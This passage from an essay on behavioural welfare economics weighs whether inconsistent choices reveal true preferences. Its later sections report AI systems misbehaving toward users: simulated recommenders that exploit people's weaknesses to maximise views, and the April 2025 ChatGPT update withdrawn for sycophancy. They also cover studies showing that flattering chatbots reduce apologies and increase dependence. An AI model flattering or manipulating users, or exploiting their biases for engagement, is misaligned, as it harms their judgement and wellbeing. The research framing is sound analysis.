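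These checks do not remove the pressure. Only the students with inconsistent choices read that they had chosen one option in one question and the other option in another, and most people would take that as a hint. A student who wants to seem sensible will also accept a sensible rule and reject a silly one without thinking about the lotteries. Very few students in Benjamin and colleagues' study said they had chosen what the experimenters wanted, but someone who cares about seeming sensible is unlikely to admit that.

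She may also care about being consistent even when nobody is watching. This self-image motive makes her revision ambiguous, just as it did her original choice. Suppose the worker sees that her choices among the bonuses go in a circle, and she gives up the travel card for the voucher. She may have realised that she likes the voucher more. Or she may still prefer the travel card when those are the only two on offer, but dislike being someone whose choices go in a circle. The assistant could let her revise in private and ask again a month later, without reminding her of the circle. If she goes back to the travel card, she probably revised more to avoid the circle than because she preferred the voucher.

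## Is there a consistent set of true preferences beneath the errors?

If the worker swaps the travel card for the voucher and calls her earlier choice a mistake, she implies that she wanted the voucher all along. Anyone who sets out to remove people's errors has to assume something similar about all their choices, namely that removing the errors would leave preferences that are consistent and don't depend on how the options were presented. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to recover these preferences *preference purification*. It doesn't require the general boundary between values and thinking that Goetz denied, but it does require an answer to what a person would have chosen if nothing had gone wrong.

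### What a better-informed person would want

In a 1977 essay, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for drug B because he believes it is the best treatment. B would do nothing for his type of pneumonia, but drug A would cure him. His informed preference is for A, since he would choose it if he knew the medical facts.

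Ron wants to get well and is wrong only about how, but a drug addict may know all the facts and still be torn about taking the drug. Harsanyi's rule is to accept whatever the addict himself concludes after careful reflection, so two addicts who behave the same way can have opposite true preferences. If an addict decides that he would be better off without the drug, and shows he means it by seeking medical help, then that is his real preference, even if he gives in whenever the urge comes. The same holds if he decides, after equally careful thought, that he would rather keep taking it.

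Philosophers developed similar accounts of what is good for a person. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind. Someone who has avoided dogs since one bit her as a child might lose her aversion after picturing often enough how rarely dogs bite.

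In his 1986 version, Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller who doesn't know he is dehydrated craves milk, which is hard to digest in his condition. A version of him who understood his condition would want him to drink clear fluids. Railton's question is about what the informed self would want for the actual self because the two may need different things. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that someone who already had all publicly available information might have no desire to read or learn. We can't infer from this whether an ignorant person should read, and Railton's informed self could still recommend a book to her.

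### Purifying a choice of lunch

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought this idea into public policy with a cafeteria example. Customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter, and the director has to put something there. Thaler and Sunstein want her to make the customers "better off, as judged by themselves". They describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

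Suppose a customer called Joe takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is in front. He will pay up to 50 cents more for the cake than for the fruit in the first case, and up to 30 cents more for the fruit in the second. To purify his choices, an economist might assume that he has a fixed underlying preference and that the display distorts it. If d is the extra amount the cake is really worth to him, and the display adds b to whichever dish is in front, then

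d + b = 50 and d − b = −30

so b is 40 and d is 10. With the distortion removed, Joe prefers the cake by 10 cents, and the director should put it in front.

But the economist had to assume that the display has an equally strong effect for both dishes. Perhaps the sight of cake makes Joe's mouth water and the sight of fruit doesn't, or perhaps he always notices cake but notices fruit only when it is right in front of him.

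| Assumption | Display adds to cake | Display adds to fruit | Joe's purified preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It affects both dishes equally | 40 cents | 40 cents | Cake, by 10 cents |
| It affects only the cake | 80 cents | 0 | Fruit, by 30 cents |
| It affects only the fruit | 0 | 80 cents | Cake, by 50 cents |

All three rows are consistent with everything Joe does. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Even an economist who is sure that the display distorts Joe's choice still needs to know what he would choose without the distortion.

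Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which failed for the cereal shopper, requires less because it leaves two options unranked when a person's choices between them conflict. Before applying it, they discard suspect choices, those made when something impaired the person's ability to take in information, process it or act on it. If a trolley hid the fruit on Monday, or a sign wrongly described the cake as sugar-free on Tuesday, the economist discards Joe's choice from that day.

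According to Thoma, Bernheim later tightened the test for a mistake. A choice counts as mistaken only if the person misunderstood her options in a way that conflicts with information she had, and would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding. Someone who misreads a sign and takes the cake has not made a mistaken choice if she would have taken it anyway.

Joe understood his options on the ordinary days, so the rule counts those choices, even though they conflict. It can then rank the dishes only when the price difference is large. Joe always takes the cake if it is more than 30 cents cheaper than the fruit, and always takes the fruit if it is more than 50 cents cheaper than the cake. For prices in between, the economist has to accept that there is no answer. Accepting this is honest, but if a cafeteria charges the same for both dishes, its director gets no guidance about which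 to put in front.

### An inner agent with no psychology

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that the economists who want a complete answer are relying on something they have not described, a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the shell gives the agent incomplete information, distorts its calculations and fails to carry out its decisions. Purification tries to work out what the agent wanted despite these errors. Infante and colleagues think that behavioural economists, who set out to replace the imaginary rational chooser of older economics with real people, have kept that chooser and placed it inside them.

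To show what is wrong with this, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and has read everything ever published. He is otherwise just like Joe. They ask whether he would take the same dish wherever it stood on the counter.

SuperReasoner knows exactly how each dish would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but he may find that these facts don't settle whether to put health or enjoyment first today. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whichever dish is in front. Infante and colleagues can identify no principle of good reasoning that he would break by following that feeling. He could invent a settled ranking to satisfy someone who thinks rationality requires one, but it would hardly be a ranking that Joe had all along.

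A defender could answer that people without a settled ranking are easy to exploit. Suppose the worker, whose choices among the three bonuses go in a circle, starts with the voucher. She pays $1 to swap it for the travel card, another $1 to swap that for the gym pass, and a third to get the voucher back. She has lost $3 and has the same bonus as before. But a person who refuses all swaps is also safe from this trick, as Infante and colleagues note, and her choices needn't follow any ranking, because she keeps whatever she starts with.

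The other half of their case is that the inner agent lacks a psychological explanation. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Deliberate thinking evolved later, as an addition to the automatic kind, and there is no obvious reason why it should be able to rank everything on its own, as the inner agent would have to. The best explanation of Joe's lunches is that people give more weight to what they are attending to. This explains his choice of cake and his choice of fruit in the same way, and calling one of them an error adds nothing to the explanation.

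Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's earlier, inconsistent answers about risky treatments. They proposed that the doctor estimate how heavily the patient weighed different probabilities, then recalculate as if he had weighed each at face value. Applied to Allais's gambles, this method would correct someone who cares more about an increase from a 99 to a 100 percent chance than about an increase from 10 to 11 percent. But that person read the probabilities correctly and could repeat them if asked, so the method would be correcting a mistaken belief that he never held.

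Infante and colleagues don't object to the doctor's calculation as a practical way to reach a decision. They compare it to a study of unemployment that needs one address for every job seeker. Some people have two homes and some have none, so the researcher assigns addresses more or less arbitrarily, without claiming to have discovered where those people really live. They also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. A household that pays more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing has made one, since price ranks the tariffs whatever the household thinks. There is no such ranking for cake and fruit, or for the coffee mugs in a 1990 experiment, which students valued at a median of $7.12 when they already owned one and $3.12 when they were choosing between a mug and money. It seems irrational for ownership to make so much difference, but that doesn't show whether the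 first figure is too high or the second too low.

### Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman agreed that people have no inner rational agents but denied that purification needs them. He described a version of Joe who cares about his health and appearance in general, sometimes binges on sugar, and deeply regrets it afterwards. Anyone who knows these facts can conclude that health matters more to Joe than sweets and that he would take the fruit if he were rational, without supposing that he has an inner rational agent.

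Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *'On the Econ within'* by adding detail to Joe's story. Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can stick too rigidly to their resolutions. When he sees his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had arrived at the cafeteria hungry and found he had only enough money for the fruit, he would have regretted missing the cake. Hausman has to treat Joe's judgment at the mirror as the authority on what he wants, and his judgment at the counter as confused. Asking Joe which judgment reflects his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

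The same difficulty affects Harsanyi's addict. Harsanyi used careful reflection as the test of true preferences, but an addict may reflect carefully in a clinic and reach one conclusion, then reflect carefully on a Friday night and reach another. His visit to the clinic is good evidence of what he prefers because he gave something up to go, but he also gives something up for every dose, so the doses are evidence too.

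*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* offers one way to decide between the two Joes. It proposes that a person's true preferences are those that fit a plan grounded in a stable commitment, one she both endorses and feels. If Joe has such a commitment to eating well, the cake is a lapse even while he is enjoying it. The proposal does not cover every choice, and would not cover the Joe who thinks resolutions should sometimes give way.

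A later defence of purification takes up Hausman's idea without relying on any account of how preferences form. It defines Joe's purified preferences as those of an imaginary Joe whose beliefs, intentions and preferences all fit together, and who otherwise differs from the real Joe as little as possible. No part of the real Joe has to have produced them. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) makes the same reply to the charge that purification assumes an inner agent. He argues that an economist can assess whether someone's preferences are accurate and consistent without knowing what process led to them.

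This answers the complaint about missing psychology, but it doesn't give a single answer when a person could become consistent in more than one way. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that he has to choose the fruit to do so, and intends to choose the cake. He could become consistent by dropping either intention. Each takes one change, so both consistent versions of Joe seem equally close to the real one. One could choose between them on the grounds that health is generally good for people, or that giving up on it would clash with much else that Joe wants. The second reason is better because it is at least based on Joe's own wants. The first may well be correct, but an economist who relies on it is no longer finding out what Joe wants.

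### Can one person judge every life?

Harsanyi, Brandt and Railton require the imagined self to be consistent and to know everything relevant. When the choice is between ways of living, that includes knowing what each life would be like from the inside. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single person could know this. Suppose the worker could stay in the close-knit town where she grew up, where nobody has ever thought of living differently, or move away and live among strangers. Part of the experience of living in the town is not having the other life in mind, so if her informed self remembers both lives, she can't experience the first as the townspeople do. She could live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but someone would still have to remember and compare both at the end, and it isn't clear whose tastes that person would have.

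Connie Rosati added in 1995 that a person who had taken in so much would have a different character. People with different characters notice and care about different things, so there may be no single point of view that does justice to every life. Even if there were, the worker could reasonably ask why she should accept the judgment of someone so unlike her. The economist Tyler Cowen had already objected that a self with a radically different brain is a different individual and cannot judge his welfare.

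Fumagalli concedes much of this and defends a more modest standard. He asks which preferences a person can form from accurate information and careful judgement about the options she actually has, and he lets the amount of information vary with the choice. Joe then needs to know about cake and fruit, not about every life he might have led. This avoids most of Sobel's and Rosati's objections. But somebody has to decide how much information is enough, and for a choice like leaving town, that decision could determine which preference the person forms.

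David Enoch asked in 2005 why we should judge what is good for people by what they would want under ideal conditions, rather than by what they actually want. It makes sense to check the time on a watch that works properly, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. In the same way, if some things are good for Joe regardless of what he wants, he is more likely to detect them when he is well informed. But philosophers who hold that things are good for Joe *because* he would want them can't give this reason, since on their view there is no independent fact for him to detect. They may be adding the ideal conditions only to avoid conclusions they don't like.

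Sobel later replied that information ensures that a person's desire is for the thing they will actually get. Ron wants a drug that cures him, and he asks for B only because he thinks it is that drug. This seems a good reason to correct Ron's choice, but it is a much weaker reason to correct Joe's, because Joe knows exactly what the cake is whichever end of the counter it is on.

### Would a wish to conform survive?

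Hausman includes conformity, inattention, overconfidence and addiction among the flaws that make preferences a poor guide to welfare, in a list that Infante and colleagues quote. Harsanyi, by contrast, counts social status and other people's love and respect among the things people really want, and adds that people want the real things, not a pleasant illusion of them. But he calls a preference spurious if someone has talked himself into it because it is fashionable.

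Three workers might leave the $100 bonus unclaimed because they think their colleagues look down on people who claim it. Each then learns all the relevant facts and thinks them over. The first finds out that her colleagues don't mind, so she claims it. Like the Saudi men who learned their neighbours' views, she may care about approval as much as before, but that no longer stops her from claiming. The second finds out that her colleagues mind very much, and she still prefers their respect to the money. The third realises that she has avoided ridicule ever since some unpleasant years at school, and her desire to avoid it fades once she sees where it came from, as Brandt would predict of some desires.

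So a wish to conform can remain after idealisation, depending on the person. The commenter's claim that most people want to conform more than they want to be rich then depends on how many people are like the second worker. The conformity experiments can't settle that, because a student in Bern who gave up a franc to agree with five actors might, after reflection, have stood by the choice or been embarrassed by it.

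If the wish survives for only some people, an average can be misleading. Suppose that 60 of the 100 workers in an office each value their colleagues' respect at $150, the other 40 place no value on it, and anyone who receives the $100 bonus publicly loses that respect. The average worker values respect at $90, so a manager who relies on the average will pay everyone the bonus in public. This leaves each of the 60 workers $50 worse off, but paying no one would deprive each of the other 40 of $100.

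A person's informed preferences can also depend on what other people know. In Bernheim's model, the man who would rather wear pyjamas wears a suit because his colleagues will guess his taste from his clothes. He would still wear it if he were fully informed, since his reason is sound. But if his colleagues were fully informed too, they would already know his taste, so he would have no reason to wear the suit, even though he wanted their esteem just as much. None of the accounts above was designed to settle how much we should assume other people know.

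### Protecting choices without ranking them

The manager could offer a confidential form and let each worker decide whether to claim. The 40 who don't care about respect could claim, and so could any of the 60 who minded only what others would think. The manager wouldn't need to know which workers were in which group.

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics of the inner agent, would build welfare economics on measures like this. Under his *opportunity criterion*, people are better off whenever they gain options without losing any, regardless of what they then choose or how inconsistent they are. He also addresses citizens, rather than the well-meaning planner whom Thaler and Sunstein advise. Those citizens might know that the order of the dishes sways them and still want their government to respect what they pick.

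The criterion gives little guidance to the cafeteria director deciding which dishes to put in front, because the same dishes are available either way. It also can't rank two situations when each includes options the other lacks. For example, the average student on TikTok would have paid for everyone on campus to lose the app. A ban would take away the option of using TikTok but add the option of living on a campus where nobody uses it. The criterion is clearer about a smoker who wishes the corner shop would stop selling cigarettes. Although he wants the change, the criterion counts it as a loss because it would only take away an option.

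Thoma thinks Sugden gave up on ranking options too soon. She accepts his case against complete latent preferences and puts it as a dilemma. If these preferences are actual states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement at the time, which is not a believable description of people who choose as Allais did. If they are only what a person would want in other circumstances, it is unclear why they should count as that person's own. Thoma instead starts from more basic desires, such as those for health, taste and saving money. People combine these into a preference only when they have to choose, and the desires are often too vague to determine a single way of combining them.

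On this reading, Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not assume an inner agent. If Joe takes the fruit wherever it is displayed when it is more than 50 cents cheaper, that is good evidence that the fruit serves his desires better overall at that price. If his choice changes with the display, he has probably made no mistake, and each choice is a permissible way of balancing what he cares about. The range of prices for which the rule gives no answer then reflects something real about Joe and not just the economist's ignorance. Thoma's own doubt is about discarding mistakes. Someone who defers to people's views about what is good for them, even when those views are wrong, may find it hard to explain why she overrules their views about how to achieve it.

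There may be no method that avoids a choice of this kind. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) argue in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* that economists should say openly which values they bring to the problem. One such value is that a person's welfare must not depend on the context she chooses in. Another is consumer sovereignty, the view that whatever she chooses is best for her. An economist could hold both if people's choices never varied with context. Joe's choices do vary, so Thaler and Sunstein give up consumer sovereignty and keep the requirement that welfare not depend on context, while Sugden does the reverse.

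Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose a weaker form of sovereignty, which they call consumer autonomy. An economist should not automatically treat a choice as authoritative if something the person might consider irrelevant influenced her without her knowledge. The remedy is to tell her. The cafeteria director could put up a sign explaining that most customers take whatever is in front. If Joe reads it and starts walking to the far end of the counter, the display had been influencing him in a way he didn't want. If he reads it, shrugs and takes the cake, the director has no grounds for calling that a mistake, even though he would have taken the fruit the day before. The sign would not be enough for an addict, who may know exactly what is influencing him and be unable to stop it.

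## What could a far more capable observer do with a model of our biases?

A cafeteria director who knows that customers take whatever is in front can warn them with a sign, or say nothing and put the most profitable dish there. Anyone with a good model of how people choose can likewise warn people about their biases or exploit them. The stakes are higher if the model belongs to a machine that predicts people much better than they predict themselves.

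The harm that a model of our biases could do depends partly on whether its builder labels people's lapses as preferences or biases. Suppose a digital assistant has learned that the worker doesn't return forms. If its builder labelled this a preference, an assistant designed to give her what she wants will keep forms from her, including the one worth $100. If its builder labelled it a bias, an assistant that works for a shop can sell her a phone with a $100 rebate that she has to claim by form and probably won't.

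### Paying to keep what she already has

The worker prefers the voucher to the gym pass, the gym pass to the travel card and the travel card to the voucher, so she can pay for three swaps and end up where she started. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. The trader who offers the swaps only has to predict what she will pick from each pair. He doesn't need to know which of her preferences, if any, is a mistake.

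If she knows about all three offers in advance, she can see that the last swap would return her to the voucher with less money, so she stops at the travel card. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a money pump that works on people who look ahead. The worker has the voucher, and the trader tells her his whole plan. If she pays him $1 now, he will go away. If she refuses, he will offer her the gym pass for her voucher, and if she refuses that too, he will offer her the travel card.

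She works backwards from the last step, where she would take the travel card because she prefers it to the voucher. That makes the step before a choice between the gym pass and the travel card, and she would take the gym pass. So she is now choosing between ending up with the gym pass and paying $1 to keep the voucher. She pays as long as she likes the voucher better by more than a dollar, though she could have kept it for free by turning down every offer.

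Gustafsson uses cases like this to argue that circular preferences are irrational. The argument works only if the trader knows nothing about the coming offers that his victim doesn't, because even a rational person can lose money to someone who knows more. A far more capable observer could use its greater knowledge to take money even from people whose preferences are perfectly consistent, for instance by selling them shares that it expects to fall. A model of their biases would give it another way to do so.

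### A simulated video recommender

Gorman and Armstrong tested their warning about machines that learn people's irrationalities on a simulated system that recommends one video a day. Each video has ten features, scored from 0 to 1. Five are things users may enjoy, such as the genre, the storyline and the characters. The other five are tricks that keep people watching, such as cliffhangers and listicles. Each user has ten matching numbers, five for her tastes and five for how susceptible she is to each trick. If Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user on the five tastes, and Δ_p is the distance on the five tricks, the probability that she watches to the end is

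P = e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

If a video is off by 0.1 on every feature, both squared distances are 0.05 and she watches it about 90 percent of the time. Only the tastes affect how much good it does her. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to her, and whatever she would have done instead is worth 0. A video off by 0.1 on each taste is worth 5, and one off by 0.2 on each is worth −10.

Every day the system chooses from 1,000 new, randomly generated videos. Four versions of it pick the video that the user seems most likely to finish, and learn from whether she finishes it. The first starts with no information about her, the second with a description of her tastes, the third with a description of her weaknesses, and the fourth with both. A fifth version, which Gorman and Armstrong call "aligned", always picks the video that best fits her tastes. They averaged the results over 150 simulated users.

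The version that started with both sets of numbers got its videos watched about 77 percent of the time and left users at about −2.4, worse off than if they had done something else. The aligned version got its videos watched only about 46 percent of the time but left users at about +3. Of the four versions that pursued views, the one that started with tastes did the least harm, though it did more as it learned the users' weaknesses. The one that started with weaknesses did the most harm at first and less as it learned their tastes. The users' scores under all four moved towards −2.4.

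Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to learn people's irrationalities than their values. An AI that has learned only people's values has to offer them something decent to achieve its aims, whereas one that has learned only their weaknesses has to exploit them. Armstrong (2022) says in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* that this holds for AIs at every level of power and alignment. Even an AI that its developers mean to align is a risk, because they will probably have to refine its normative assumptions by trial and error. Until they finish, its aims will be slightly wrong, and it could use anything it has learned about people's weaknesses to pursue them.

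### How much of the harm comes from the aim?

The aligned version and the fully informed version that pursues views use their information for different aims, which accounts for the gap between +3 and −2.4. The four versions that share an aim eventually converge, and their starting information affects only how much users lose before then. Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge in a footnote that aiming to get one video watched serves neither the users nor the company, which would rather keep its customers for years.

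The labels "tastes" and "weaknesses" make no difference to a system that optimizes for views. The formula adds the two squared distances, so the system can use all ten numbers without distinguishing the five weaknesses from the five tastes. This symmetry is also why starting with the weaknesses got exactly as many videos watched as starting with the tastes. Withholding a list of biases from such a system would therefore protect users only for a while, since it would learn from their viewing what keeps them watching.

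The size of the harm depends on the pay-offs that Gorman and Armstrong chose. A 77 percent chance of watching corresponds to a total squared distance of about 0.26. Tastes account for about half of that, or 0.13, so a video that the user finishes is worth about 10 − 13 = −3 to her. She finishes 77 percent of them, which gives an average of about −2.3, close to the reported −2.4. If she had less to do with her time, so that the 10 in the formula were 30, the system optimized for views would leave her at about +13 and the aligned one at about +12, because she would skip more than half of the aligned system's excellent suggestions.

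A more powerful system would also do less harm in this model. With a few thousand videos a day to choose from instead of 1,000, the system that pursues views could usually find one that suited both the user's weaknesses and her tastes, so that she gained by watching. This is because good videos cost the system nothing. Gorman and Armstrong's warning applies more strongly where giving people something of value is expensive. For example, a shop that can sell a phone by offering a rebate that goes unclaimed saves the cost of making a better phone.

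The aligned version also shows why a helper might need to know about biases. Suppose one day's list includes these two videos:

| | Squared distance from her tastes | Squared distance from her weaknesses | Value if she watches | Chance that she watches | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.03 | 0.80 | 7 | 44% | 3.1 |
| Video B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 78% | 3.9 |

The aligned version recommends A, since it looks only at her tastes. A helper that also considered her weaknesses would recommend B, which is slightly less good but which she is much more likely to watch. Similarly, an assistant can remind the worker about her bonus at the right moment only if it has some idea of when she forgets things. She would probably not object to the reminder, but she might object to a helper that uses cliffhangers on her, even for her own good. Gorman and Armstrong note that people may suffer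 from merely suspecting that someone is exploiting their irrationalities.

So their conclusion seems right for a system whose aims are bad or unfinished, but too strong for one whose aims are good. Their advice to learn values directly is also hard to put into practice. Armstrong had already shown that behaviour alone doesn't reveal values, so somebody has to tell the system which things are values. If the system instead learns from what people click on and watch, it learns their weaknesses too.

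### When a well-meaning host refills the bowl

The other danger is that an observer with good aims could misread our behavior. Gorman and Armstrong mention a field experiment with a recommender system in which some clicks were a sign that users were having trouble finding what they wanted. A designer who counts every click as a preference will build a system that makes things harder to find.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to a party where a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host may refill the bowl to be kind, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. To separate this problem from greed, they model a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy but which can measure only how long they stay.

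In the model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each video, there is a probability p that the impulsive side is hooked and goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered side decides. It gets an average value v from each video while it is still interested, which it remains after each video with probability q. Staying for a video always costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected length of a visit and its expected value to the considered side are

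length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos she wants to see, and the second covers those she watches afterwards because she can't stop. The considered side also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't if the expected value is negative. The table shows what happens with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9 as the platform raises p by making its videos more "moreish".

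| Chance that a video hooks her | Videos per visit | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 (a visit would be worth −9, so she stays away) |

The platform sees her visits grow from 10 videos to 19 and concludes that she is happier, but then she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, maximising the length of visits leaves her with exactly zero net benefit, which in this example happens at 20 videos.

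The platform could also have got her to watch 14 videos by making them interesting for longer, and the visit would then have been worth 14 to her instead of 6. The length of her visits doesn't show which the platform did. If videos that are harder to stop watching are also better, the length and value of her visits may both rise for a while, but the longest visits are again worth nothing to her.

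In the simulated recommender, videos varied at random, so a large enough collection was bound to contain some that suited the user in every way. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the available content may be more like junk food, which is hard to make both irresistible and healthy, or more like salad, which a host can safely refill. They say a platform needs an accurate model of its users' inner conflicts to tell the two apart, so they too think a helper has to learn about biases.

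They openly assume in their model that the considered side is the real user. Someone who thinks the impulsive side's enjoyment also counts would put a higher value on the long visits. The model cannot show which view is right, because it is built on the first one.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment. OpenAI trains its models with rewards that combine several signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new signal and other changes together weakened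 the main signal, which had limited flattery.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

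If liking something is enough to make it a preference, OpenAI took away something people wanted. Researchers have since studied how much people like agreeable answers and how those answers affect them.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 leading models approved of what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. They then had 800 Americans discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. Those who got approval were 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise make up. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9 percent higher and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again.

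These people may have disliked criticism more than they liked flattery, since the other chatbot disapproved of them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, also included a neutral chatbot. They had 500 people talk to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The largest group, 54.6 percent, chose the agreeable one. They tended to say it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say its advice was the most objective.

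In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, those who talked to the agreeable chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who talked to the neutral one (5.5 versus 5.7 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot's effortless understanding made friends and family seem less satisfying by comparison.

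But people don't seem to want unlimited flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had participants discuss politics or improve an email with one of four versions of the same model. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82 percent of the time, the ordinary version 60 percent, and the most flattering version 9 percent. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

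Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found something similar with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest or how much to give away. When they made a chatbot more flattering than usual, people found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were perhaps a little less willing to use it again. Existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", Conlon and Schwardmann's term for the level of flattery people like best.

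Their study also found that the harm is not inevitable. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for what people were already inclined to do than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking to it than similar people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked beforehand, 82 percent expected them to move further apart. People probably ended up closer because the chatbot also gave them useful information and they had learned to discount some of its agreement. Flattery may do more damage in a quarrel, where people are judging themselves, than in a decision about a portfolio.

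A first impression may also overstate how much people will like a chatbot later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied warmth and friendliness instead of flattery. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the versions that tried to befriend them 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the more distant versions. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people who talked to the friendlier versions became increasingly sad about saying goodbye, and the conversations had no measurable benefit for their mental or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. A developer who trained a chatbot on ratings of first conversations would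 miss these later effects.

### Is flattery something people want?

The commenter who thought that people value a pleasant self-image could say that these chatbots give people what they want. Cheng and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people get satisfaction from believing they are generous and honourable, and that flattery supports this belief without requiring them to change. If self-image is a value, as in the economic models that include it, someone who gives something up for praise isn't necessarily making a mistake.

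Whether flattery gives users what they want largely depends on what they think they are getting. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people likewise saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. These users seem to want an impartial judgement in their favour. More flattery gives them what they ask for but not the impartiality they want, just as Harsanyi's patient Ron asked for a drug that wouldn't give him the cure he wanted.

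Other users may know that the chatbot is on their side. People call a friend after a bad day without expecting an impartial opinion, and nobody thinks this is irrational. Those who chose the agreeable chatbot because it was easy to talk to may have wanted the same thing. This comfort need not mislead them. In the study of attitude extremity, people enjoyed the flattering chatbots for the validation, but their views became more extreme and more certain because the chatbots presented only one side of the facts. A chatbot could therefore be kind to a user while telling her both sides, and she might enjoy it nearly as much.

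To find out what a particular user wants, the chatbot could tell her that it would have praised her whatever she had done. If the praise then means nothing to her, she wanted an honest opinion. If she still enjoys it, she may like hearing praise for its own sake. Cheng and colleagues ran only a weaker test, telling some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its flattery influenced them just as much. A warning may therefore not undo the effect, even for people who would rather not be flattered.

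A developer who records self-image as one of a user's values also has to specify what would satisfy it. The worker may want to be generous or to believe that she is, and these wishes usually lead her to do the same things. A sufficiently skilled assistant could satisfy one without the other. To help her be generous, it might remind her about the collection for a sick colleague, which would cost her $20 and make her a little uneasy. It could instead persuade her in one sentence that she is already generous, and she would probably rate that response positively.
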